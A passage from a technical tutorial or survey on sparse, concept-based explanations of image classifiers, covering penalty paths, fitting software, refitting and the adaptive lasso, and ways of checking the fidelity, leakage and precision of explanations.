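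A regularization path rarely contains a model with exactly the target average number of concepts per class. Srivastava and colleagues take the closest model and remove its smallest weights until the average is exactly five. In the resulting models, most classes have about five concepts and a few have more.

Removing weights this way is safest when the fitted model is already close to the target. Du and colleagues tested a cruder approach by replacing their model's own method for producing sparse weights with a forced selection of 30 concepts. With a ResNet50, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 61.5% on ImageNet but rose slightly on Places365, from 49.1% to 49.9%. Their model generates its weights with a second network, so the change in accuracy could be different for an L1 fit.

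A target of five concepts can be far below the bend in the accuracy curve. When Norrenbrock and colleagues limited a ResNet50 to about five of its own features per class on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 62.2% before fine-tuning. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that an L1-type penalty alone was unstable at about five concepts per neuron, and added a second selection step.

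*Concept Flow Models* (2026) objects that tuning the penalty to reach a target count can be laborious and depends on the dataset. Computing a path removes much of this work because one run covers the whole range of counts, but each new dataset still needs its own path.

When people have to read the explanation, a target number of concepts is the best starting point, because it reflects how many the reader can use. The path then shows how much fidelity is lost by keeping to that limit. In the invented example, a limit of 32 concepts selects $\lambda = 100$, and accepting 21 more would raise fidelity by five points. An auditor might want the extra concepts, but a lay reader probably would not.

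### Why cross-validation keeps extra concepts

Cross-validation repeats the fit with different photographs left out each time and selects the $\lambda$ that predicts best on the left-out photographs. It usually keeps more concepts than a reader needs, partly because it doesn't penalize longer lists, so a concept that improves the match by only a hundredth of a point stays in.

Shrinkage also contributes. The same $\lambda$ that keeps irrelevant concepts out also shrinks the relevant ones, which makes predictions worse. Suppose that five concepts have a true weight of 2.0, another 100 have a true weight of zero, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 affects every unpenalised weight. With squared error and uncorrelated, rescaled concepts, the average results are:

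| $\lambda$ | Relevant concepts kept | Irrelevant concepts kept | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.3 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 4.6 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 13 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 32 | 1.00 |

(The error leaves out the noise that no model could predict.)

At $\lambda = 0.6$ the list of selected concepts is almost perfect, but the weights on the five relevant concepts have shrunk to about 1.4. Cross-validation would choose a value near 0.3, which raises those weights to about 1.7 but also selects 13 irrelevant concepts. The irrelevant concepts get small weights, so they harm the predictions less than the extra shrinkage would.

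A common compromise is to take the largest $\lambda$ whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. This shortens the list of concepts, but the choice still relies on weights that the penalty has shrunk.

### Software for fitting the path

#### glmnet

The R package glmnet fits softmax models with either penalty. In 2013, Simon and colleagues timed both on simulated data, along with msgl, a rival package for the grouped penalty. Each time is for a path of 100 values, in seconds:

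| Observations | Features | Classes | glmnet, L1 | glmnet, grouped | msgl, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 12.14 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 10 | 2.90 | 3.71 | 66.57 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 10 | 9.32 | 12.14 | 284.43 |

On the two larger problems, grouping added only about 30% to the time. But these datasets have far more features than observations, as in genetics, while a probe dataset usually has more observations than features. Having many images slows glmnet down. Wong and colleagues fitted a path for ten classes on 2,048 network features, which took glmnet 2 minutes with 1,000 images and almost 13 hours with 50,000.

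#### scikit-learn

Scikit-learn's liblinear and saga solvers still support the L1 penalty for logistic regression. According to the current documentation page, however, version 1.8 deprecated the `penalty` setting and version 1.10 will remove it. Setting `l1_ratio=1` now selects the L1 penalty. $C$ still sets its strength, so a path still goes from small values of $C$ to large ones.

Its logistic regression has no grouped penalty. For an explanation that matches the network's scores by squared error, scikit-learn's `MultiTaskLasso` does provide one.

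#### GLM-SAGA

Wong and colleagues wrote GLM-SAGA to fit elastic-net paths on a graphics processor. It works through the photographs in small batches and remembers each photograph's most recent errors, meaning the differences between the explanation's outputs and the target. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Calculate the current errors, and look up the stored ones for the same photographs.
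2. Compute the batch's gradient from the current errors, $G$, and from the stored errors, $G'$. With learning rate $\gamma$ and the average stored gradient over all photographs, $\bar{G}$, update the weights:

$$W \leftarrow W - \gamma\,(G - G' + \bar{G}).$$

3. Move every weight toward zero by $\gamma\lambda\alpha$, stopping at zero, and divide the result by $1 + \gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)$.
4. Store the new errors and update $\bar{G}$.

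The gradient of a single batch is noisy because it depends on which photographs are in the batch. As the weights settle, $G$ and $G'$ become nearly equal and most of that noise cancels, so the learning rate can stay fixed. With 2,048 features, storing one error per photograph and class instead of a full gradient cuts memory by a factor of about 2,000.

GLM-SAGA usually stops when the norm of an update to the weights is less than 0.0001. Wong and colleagues report that the number of non-zero weights has normally stopped changing by then. If a fit stops earlier, its count of non-zero weights may be wrong.

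GLM-SAGA took 33 minutes on the 50,000 images that took glmnet almost 13 hours, although glmnet was slightly faster up to about 2,000 images. GLM-SAGA ran on a graphics card, while glmnet ran on an ordinary processor. On all of ImageNet, with over a million images, GLM-SAGA fitted a path in about six hours. The sparse layers used roughly 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features per class with little loss of accuracy, which made GLM-SAGA attractive for bottleneck models. *Show and Tell* (2025) still uses it for the last layer.

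### Why plain gradient training leaves small weights

Adding the L1 penalty to the loss and training as usual in a library such as PyTorch rarely gives exact zeros. If the learning rate is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the penalty moves each weight by 0.005 per step. The weight of a useless concept might then go from 0.003 to −0.002, back to 0.003, and so on. Every non-zero weight counts as a concept, so the explanation could appear to use all of its candidates.

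Gradually lowering the learning rate makes these swings smaller, but training is then slow. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such training took about four hours for a single penalty strength. On the same problem, GLM-SAGA fitted models at 100 penalty strengths in 33 minutes.

The better solution is to threshold the weights after each update, as in step 3 of GLM-SAGA. This moves the weight of 0.003 toward zero and stops at zero instead of overshooting. For the grouped penalty, thresholding shortens each row, as in Norrenbrock and colleagues' adaptation of GLM-SAGA.

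Someone with an already trained model can apply a cut-off to its weights instead. *Concept Flow Models* treats weights smaller than 0.01 as near zero when measuring sparsity. Whether a weight is negligible depends on the concept's scale, since a weight of 0.009 adds 0.009 to the class score when a yes/no label is 1, but 0.9 when a concept score is 100. Small weights can also add up, so anyone using a cut-off should set the weights below it to zero and measure fidelity again.

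### Why shrunken weights make a poor ranking

An L1 explanation understates the strength of the concepts it keeps. In the soft-thresholding example with $\lambda = 1.5$, a concept with a true weight of 2.0 gets a weight of 0.5, and one with a true weight of 4.0 gets 2.5. A reader would think the second concept is five times as strong as the first, when it is only twice as strong.

Shrinkage can reverse the order of the concepts' weights. Suppose "floor" appears in half of the photographs and has a true weight of 1.0, while "dishwasher" appears in 2% and has a true weight of 2.0. With squared error, uncorrelated standardised concepts and a penalty of 0.2 per photograph, "floor" shrinks by 0.40 and "dishwasher" by 1.43 on the yes/no scale. The fitted weights are then 0.60 for "floor" and 0.57 for "dishwasher", so using them to rank the concepts by importance would put the weaker concept first.

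Wong and colleagues suggest another ranking, by the order in which features enter the path. In their examples, features that entered earlier seemed closer in meaning to the class. This ranking doesn't depend on the shrunken sizes, but overlap can still make it misleading. In the earlier example, "nightstand" entered first although the network did not use it.

### Refitting the surviving concepts

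The simplest correction is to use the penalty only to choose concepts, then refit the model without it. After an L1 fit, weights that were zero stay at zero in the refit, whereas after a grouped fit, every class uses all the selected concepts. In the uncorrelated example, the penalty had shrunk a weight of 2.0 to 0.5, and refitting restores it to 2.0.

Refitting also enlarges the weights of concepts that were selected by chance. In the example with five relevant and 100 irrelevant concepts, refitting at $\lambda = 0.6$ reduces the prediction error from 2.00 to 0.32. Refitting at 0.3, the value that cross-validation would select, raises the error from 0.83 to 2.29 because the penalty no longer shrinks the accidental weights of the 13 irrelevant concepts. It is therefore better to refit at every point on the path before comparing validation fidelity, which in this example would favour the shorter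 list at $\lambda = 0.6$. Using new photographs for the refit also helps, since a concept selected because of a chance miscount in one sample is unlikely to benefit as much from chance in another.

With cross-entropy, a refitted weight can grow without limit if the concept never appears in a class, as in the earlier saucepan example. A small squared penalty in the refit prevents this.

Refitting cannot correct a bad selection. Over part of the path in the nightstand example, L1 kept "lamp" and "nightstand" and dropped "bed". Refitting those two gives weights of 1.4 for "lamp" and 2.4 for "nightstand", so "nightstand", which the network ignores, becomes the strongest concept in the explanation.

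#### The relaxed lasso

The relaxed lasso, which Nicolai Meinshausen proposed in 2007, removes only part of the shrinkage. A common version averages the L1 weights and the refitted weights, in a proportion that can be chosen by validation. If a concept's L1 weight is 0.5 and its refitted weight is 2.0, an equal mixture gives 1.25.

This is safer than a full refit when the data are noisy, because concepts selected by chance keep smaller weights. But it adds a second setting to tune, and it doesn't change which concepts L1 selected.

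#### The adaptive lasso

The adaptive lasso, introduced by Hui Zou in 2006, changes the selection as well as the weights. It starts with a rough estimate $\hat{w}_j$ of each weight, often from a fit without a penalty, and charges less for concepts that already look strong:

$$\lambda \sum_j \frac{\lvert w_j \rvert}{\lvert \hat{w}_j \rvert}.$$

The table compares the methods for uncorrelated concepts. L1 uses $\lambda = 1.5$, and the adaptive lasso uses $\lambda = 2.25$, which gives it the same cut-off.

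| Weight without a penalty | L1 | Relaxed, equal mixture | Adaptive | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.44 | 4.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.8 | −0.3 | −1.05 | −0.55 | −1.8 |

The adaptive lasso shrinks strong concepts least. It can also avoid the nightstand error. With enough data, the unpenalised fit gives "nightstand" a weight near zero, which makes its penalty very large and keeps it out of the explanation.

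It also reduces the advantage of common concepts. When concepts are uncorrelated and the rough estimates come from an unpenalised squared-error fit, a concept is kept if it explains more than a fixed amount of variation, however the labels are scaled. "Dishwasher" then enters before "floor" because it explains more of the variation in kitchens.

The adaptive lasso depends on the rough estimates used to set its penalties. If "bed" and "pillow" appear in almost the same photographs, their unpenalised weights can differ widely between samples, which makes the selection unstable too. If the estimates come from an earlier L1 fit, any concept with a zero weight in that fit gets an infinite penalty and cannot be selected. Ridge estimates are more stable when concepts overlap, but they bring back some of the dependence on scaling.

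Ordinary software can fit the adaptive version of the grouped penalty. The user multiplies each concept's column by the length of its row in the rough fit, runs the usual grouped fit, and then multiplies that concept's new row by the same number. With L1 the multiplier differs between classes, so this approach requires a separate model for each class.

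## Judging whether the surviving concepts explain the classifier

An explanation with few concepts and carefully refitted weights can still describe the classifier badly. This section starts with the checks that need no new labels. Every check needs photographs that were not used to fit the weights or choose $\lambda$, because the explanation will look better than it is on photographs that were.

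### Fidelity between a floor and a ceiling

A match percentage is hard to interpret without a ceiling to compare it with. For the 16 scene groups, *ELUDE* set the ceiling at 78.0%, using a linear layer on the network's own features. The concepts matched 46.2%, which is 59% of that ceiling. For indoor/outdoor classification, they reached 98% of the ceiling for that task.

Those ratios are too generous, because a constant guess already matches some outputs. Let $F$ be the explanation's match, $F_0$ the match from always naming the network's most common class, and $F_1$ the ceiling. A fairer score is

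$$\frac{F - F_0}{F_1 - F_0}.$$

For example, if 30% of the network's outputs were "home/hotel", the 16-group explanation would score 34% instead of 59%. The floor matters most when one class dominates. If a classifier finds a defect in 2% of photographs, an explanation with no concepts matches 98% of its outputs but scores zero.

The ceiling is best read as an estimate of what a linear model can learn from this probe dataset, not as a strict limit. The last layer of the full 365-scene network is linear on those features, so a perfect match exists, and a newly fitted layer misses it only because it has too few photographs to learn from. Merging the scenes into 16 groups makes a match harder, since one linear score per group cannot always reproduce a choice among many scenes. A score far below the ceiling suggests that the concept list is missing something.

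#### Two bird classifiers

Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained two classifiers of the 200 bird species in CUB: a standard ResNet18 and a bottleneck model that predicts 112 attributes, such as bill shape and throat colour, and computes the species from those predictions. Using yes/no labels for 112 attributes, the L1 explanation matched 29.4% of the bottleneck model's outputs and 26.6% of the ResNet18's.

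Yes/no attribute labels reproduced only 29.4% of the bottleneck's outputs, which is surprising because the bottleneck computes its answers from attribute scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the scores' continuous values, which the bottleneck's builders had found critical to its accuracy.

A shortage of photographs may have contributed to the gap, since the fit had only about 17 per species, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Adding eight unlabelled directions from the network's features, fitted on the same photographs, raised the match above 80%.

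The 2.8-point difference between the two networks is weak evidence that the bottleneck relies more on the attributes. It amounts to about 32 of some 1,160 test photographs, and each percentage has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The number of extra directions is stronger evidence, because the standard network needed 32 of them to pass 80%.

#### Two numbers for each class

The overall figure can hide classes that the explanation never predicts, as it did in *ELUDE*. The share recovered for each class can also mislead, because an explanation can recover a class by predicting it too often. This may be why *ELUDE*'s explanation recovered 99% of "home/hotel". It recovered no more than 14.2% of any of the other five indoor groups, and it probably labelled many of their photographs "home/hotel".

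Suppose the network labels 400 photographs "home/hotel" and the explanation labels 900 that way, including 396 of the 400. The explanation recovers 99% of the network's "home/hotel" labels, but only 44% of its own "home/hotel" labels match the network's. Reporting both percentages for every class reveals this overprediction. If either is near zero, a reader should not rely on that class's column.

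#### Fidelity on the classifier's mistakes

If a network is right about 80% of photographs, a model that always predicts the true label matches 80% of the network's outputs without learning anything specific to the network. Measuring fidelity separately on the photographs the network gets wrong shows whether an explanation has the same problem. An explanation that matches 85% of the correct outputs and 10% of the errors mostly describes the classes and would be little help in finding the cause of the errors.

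#### Whether the probe photographs are typical

Fidelity on the probe dataset may not carry over to the photographs the classifier is usually given. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study a similar problem in models that learn concepts from one dataset and apply them to another. They derive an upper bound on the concept error in the new dataset. The bound rises with the difference between the two sets of images, which they estimate by training a simple classifier to tell the sets apart.

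The same test is easy to run on a probe dataset. If a simple classifier can separate the probe photographs from the usual ones, fidelity may still be fine, but labelling a few hundred of the usual photographs and measuring fidelity on them is worthwhile.

### Whether the strongest concepts are enough

Readers tend to look only at the largest weights in a column. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested whether this overlooks weights that matter, using the networks' own features instead of concepts. They measured accuracy with only the $k$ largest weights for each class, then with only the remaining weights. They compared each network's original dense layer with a sparse one, using $k = 10$ for images and $k = 5$ for text.

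| Task and layer | All features | Top $k$ only | The rest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Ten Places365 scenes, dense | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% |
| Ten Places365 scenes, sparse | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
| Positive or negative text, dense | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% |
| Positive or negative text, sparse | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |

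On ImageNet, the sparse layer lost 2.5 points when restricted to its top ten features, while the dense layer lost 15.6. The failure was worst in the dense text model. With only its five strongest features, it did little better than guessing, and removing them barely hurt its performance, so an explanation based on them would have described features the model hardly depended on.

The dense layer for the ten scenes kept its accuracy using only its ten strongest features, but it also kept its accuracy using all the features except those ten. A list of the ten would work as a summary, but it would be wrong to say that the model depends on them.

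These figures measure accuracy on the true labels. Counting how many predictions change is a better way to judge an explanation. Srivastava and colleagues counted these changes on CUB after keeping only the five largest weights for each class. They compared their own model with Label-free CBM and with LaBo and LM4CV, two other bottleneck models that take their concepts from a language model.

| | VLG-CBM | Label-free CBM | LaBo | LM4CV |
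|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed | 0.12% | 49.21% | 81.40% | 98.34% |

The low figure for VLG-CBM is not as impressive as it looks, because that model already used only five concepts per class on average, so pruning removed very little. The test is informative only when $k$ is well below the number of non-zero weights. Wong and colleagues' ImageNet result meets that condition, since their sparse layers used 20 to 30 features per class. The NCC measures much the same thing for single decisions.

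#### Whether people can predict the model

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the features to predict the model's output. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw pictures representing five features of an unnamed class, along with the features' weights. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the class. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class, whether or not it belonged to the class.

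Over 1,000 tasks, people chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3%. Hiding the class name prevented people from relying on what they already knew about a class such as pineapples.

The study doesn't separate how clear the features are from how many there are. Five features are about a fifth of those in a sparse layer's column, but only 0.2% of the 2,048 that a dense layer uses. The result shows that five features cannot summarise a dense layer, but it doesn't necessarily show that the sparse layer's features are easier to understand.

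#### A sparse layer is a new model

The 63.0% measures how well people could predict the network with its new sparse layer, which may behave differently from the original. Similar accuracy does not show that the two networks behave alike, because two models that each classify 75% of photographs correctly can disagree on up to half of them.

In a study of toxic comments, Wong and colleagues examined Debiased-BERT, a language model trained not to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. With a sparse layer, the model appeared to treat such words as evidence against toxicity. To check, they added the word "christianity" to comments that the sparse model had correctly classified as toxic. One comment's toxicity score fell from 0.51 to 0.45, below the cut-off of 0.5.

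This confirms the behaviour in the sparse model. The original Debiased-BERT might behave the same way, since both layers use the same features, but confirming it would require running the same edits through the original layer. This check matters even more for an explanation fitted on concepts, because it doesn't use the network's features at all. If an edit changes the explanation's output but not the classifier's, the explanation is wrong about that concept, at least for that input.

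### Random concepts as a control

An explanation built on learned scores needs a control, because enough random mixtures of a network's features can approximate any linear classifier on those features. For $k$ random mixtures of $d$ features, Srivastava and colleagues bound the expected squared error by $\lambda_{\max}(1 - k/d)\lVert w \rVert^2$, where $w$ is the classifier.

The bound holds because the $k$ mixtures span a random $k$-dimensional subspace of the features, and the best layer reproduces only the part of $w$ inside that subspace. By symmetry, each of the $d$ directions holds $1/d$ of the squared length of $w$ on average, so an average share of $(d-k)/d$ is lost. Multiplying the lost squared length by $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest variance in any direction, gives the bound.

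If the features are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, then $\lambda_{\max} = 1$ and the bound is exact. With $d = 512$, 128 random concepts then reproduce on average 25% of the variation in a class's score, 256 reproduce 50%, and 512 reproduce all of it.

Real features are correlated, which makes the problem worse. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if the features vary in only $m$ directions, $m$ random scores are enough to reconstruct them exactly and apply the original classifier. If a network has 512 features that vary in only 100 directions, 100 meaningless concepts can reproduce its classifier.

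#### What happens when the count falls

In both results, the last layer could use every random score, which a sparsity penalty prevents. Srivastava and colleagues compared random concepts with their own learned ones at six NEC values from 5 to 30. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are small-image datasets with 10 and 100 classes, and CLIP is a network trained to match images with text.

| Dataset and network | Random, NEC = 5 | Random, average over NEC 5–30 | Learned, NEC = 5 | Learned, average over NEC 5–30 |
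|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 77.5% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 47.2% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 39.6% | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 41.5% | 62.0% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 40.1% | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| CUB, ResNet18 | 68.9% | 73.4% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

In most rows, limiting each class to five concepts lowers accuracy far more for random concepts than for learned ones. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a low NEC controls leakage and makes accuracy a better guide to whether the concepts are meaningful.

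The last row is an exception. With five random concepts per class, the model still classified 68.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 75.8% for learned concepts and 76.7% for the original network. It also beat Label-free CBM, which scored 53.5% on the same network at the same NEC.

This is probably because the ResNet18 had learned the same 200 species, so its features already separated them and many mixtures of those features were useful. The ImageNet results support this explanation. Random concepts scored 41.5% with a ResNet50 that had learned the ImageNet classes, but only 18.0% with CLIP. A finished classifier's features have been trained for its own classes, so we can't safely assume that using five concepts per class rules out meaningless ones. Each explanation has to be compared with one that uses the same number of random concepts. If the named concepts do only slightly better,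 their names explain little.

#### A control for yes/no labels

Random mixtures of features are the wrong control for an explanation fitted on human labels. Two simple alternatives are available:

1. Shuffle each concept's labels among the photographs and fit again. Fidelity should fall to the floor $F_0$. If it stays higher on the test photographs, information has probably slipped between the fitting and test sets.
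2. Draw random sets of concepts from the candidate list, with as many concepts as the explanation has, and fit each set. If the 16 selected concepts match 66% of outputs and random sets of 16 average 62%, the choice of concepts hardly matters and a reader should not take the list too seriously.

### Leakage through concept scores

*Task leakage* occurs when a concept's score contains more information about the class than the concept itself does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes this as

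$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y),$$

where $\hat{C}_j$ is the score, $C_j$ the true concept, $Y$ the class and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reveals about another.

If every photograph contains a bed, and half show bedrooms and half show hotel rooms, a yes/no label for "bed" is always 1 and carries no information about the class. A learned score for "bed" might be 0.9 in the hotel rooms and 0.7 in the bedrooms, which separates the two classes perfectly and so provides one bit of information. An explanation that uses the score will give "bed" a large weight, and a reader will wrongly conclude that beds distinguish hotel rooms from bedrooms.

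Human yes/no labels cannot leak in this way because they have no intermediate values and don't come from the network's features. They can still leak if the person or program assigning them had access to the class, as in the models that mark a concept only in photographs from its assigned classes.

#### Whether sparsity reduces leakage

Work from 2026 suggests that sparsity prevents the leakage that occurs when a class combines many weak, meaningless scores, but does not limit how much any one score can reveal. De Santis and colleagues use sparsity to control leakage in their comparisons, but in their test with random words, one or two meaningless concepts per prediction were enough for leakage when the labels depended on the class.

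Changing the structure of the model may help more. *Concept Flow Models* arranges the classes in a tree, with separate concepts at each branching point. With random concepts, an ordinary bottleneck keeps the classes separable once the number of concepts is proportional to the number of features. A tree with $m$ branching points needs $m$ times as many concepts. This result applies to random concepts, so it does not guarantee that concept scores won't encode the class directly.

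Good concept predictions do not rule out leakage either. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection. A model can recognise beds almost perfectly and still encode the difference between bedrooms and hotel rooms in the exact value of its bed score.

A leakage score near zero does not count in a model's favor if the model doesn't use its concepts to predict the class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four kinds of bottleneck model using two published measures. *Concept-task leakage* is the extra information a predicted concept carries about the class, and *inter-concept leakage* is the extra information two predicted concepts carry about each other. In a single run, a standard bottleneck scored 0.0523 on the first measure and 0.0124 on the second. A model called ECBM scored 0.0017 and 0.0000, but only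 because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

Even without leakage, a score can represent the wrong thing. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that always predicts "sky" and "clouds" together. Consistent mistakes like this teach the model the wrong concept, whereas random ones can cancel out over many photographs.

### Agreement with other explanations

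If two reasonable methods explain the same classifier with different concepts, at least one of the lists is incomplete. The six versions of *UFO* shared a median of only one or two of their ten strongest concepts. Two random lists of ten from *UFO*'s 309 initial candidates would share 0.3 concepts on average, so the versions agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

Small changes to a method can change which concepts it selects. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that when they allowed only positive weights, the selected concepts generally did not overlap with those selected without that restriction.

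Agreement was much better on the narrower question of which concept a single neuron responds to. *UFO* and NetDissect, which names the concept that best fits a neuron, gave the same top concept for eight of the ten neurons that NetDissect matched most clearly. Naming one neuron's concept leaves less room for alternatives than dividing the credit for "bedroom" among dozens of overlapping concepts.

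#### A case with known weights

The bird bottleneck allows a stricter test because its weights from attributes to species are available. For each species, *ELUDE* compared the ten strongest attributes in its explanation with the ten strongest in the bottleneck. The two lists shared two attributes on average. Two random lists of ten from the 112 attributes would share 0.9 on average, so the overlap was only about one attribute more than chance.

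Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck's attribute scores encode information that yes/no labels do not contain. The explanation also had very low fidelity, and an L1 penalty chooses somewhat arbitrarily among overlapping attributes. Whichever cause matters most, the explanation was mostly wrong as a description of the bottleneck's weights.

Another reason for doubt is that the standard ResNet18 and the bottleneck model get similar explanations. *ELUDE* lists the attributes that most often ranked among a species' ten strongest, and nine of the top ten are the same for both networks. Buff eyes come first on both lists, appearing for 69 species with the bottleneck and 62 with the ResNet18. This comparison is rough because it counts attributes over all species together. The networks may rely on similar attributes because they recognise the same birds, but the lists could equally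 reflect which labels happen to distinguish the species in the dataset.

Fitting the explanation a third time, to the true labels instead of a network's outputs, would help to decide whether the concepts explain the classifier. If this fit selects the same concepts, nothing in the list is specific to the network. Testing stability under resampling cannot reveal this problem, because a list that describes the dataset will also be stable.

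### Whether the concepts are in the picture

A short explanation may still be wrong about the photograph. When Srivastava and colleagues limited older bottleneck models to five concepts per class, they removed the many small contributions from other concepts, but inaccurate concepts remained. LaBo's strongest concept for one bird was that it is not "sometimes called the 'sea sparrow'", which nobody could check by looking at the photograph.

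Panousis and Marcos designed Clarity to catch such failures. Because it is a harmonic mean, it stays low if accuracy, precision or the share of inactive concepts is low. They measured it on CUB, where people have labelled 312 attributes in each photograph:

| Model | Accuracy | Inactive concepts | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, concept scores from CLIP | 58.7% | 98.0% | 18.1% | 0.36 |
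| L1, scores from a predictor trained on the labels | 71.2% | 92.7% | 44.4% | 0.63 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 83.2% | 10.9% | 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 96.2% | 16.9% | 0.35 |
| Random switches, scores from a trained predictor | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 0.72 |

(The L1 penalty here acts on switches that turn concepts on or off for each photograph, not on the weights. The model in the last row learns the probability that each switch is on.)

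In the top row, about six concepts are active for a typical photograph, but only about one of them is present in it. Post-hoc CBM is hardly better than picking attributes at random. The two birds that Panousis and Marcos show in detail have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so an attribute picked at random would be present about 9% of the time.

Precision generally rose as the models became sparser, so sparsity helps. But Label-free CBM and the model in the last row are almost equally sparse, and one has three times the precision of the other. The source of the concept scores seems to matter more than the number of concepts kept. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Label-free and Post-hoc CBM, which were designed for much larger sets of concepts.

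The usual measure of concept quality, the percentage of attributes correctly marked as present or absent, would not have shown any of this. The two L1 models score 88.2% and 89.1% on it. A model that marked every attribute as absent would score about 91% on the two example birds.

#### Checking yes/no labels

For an explanation fitted on human labels, precision is 100% by definition, as long as the labels are right. Labels from software need more checking. Srivastava and colleagues compared their object detector's labels with the human labels on CUB. The detector found 97% of the attributes that were present, but 28% of the attributes it reported were absent.

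A penalty does not detect wrong labels. If many photographs labelled "pillow" show cushions, the weight of "pillow" describes a mixture of the two. The list of surviving concepts is short enough to check by hand. For each concept, someone can look at 50 photographs labelled as containing it and 50 labelled as not containing it, which for 16 concepts means 1,600 quick judgements. A concept that fails this check needs a new name or new labels before anyone interprets its weight.
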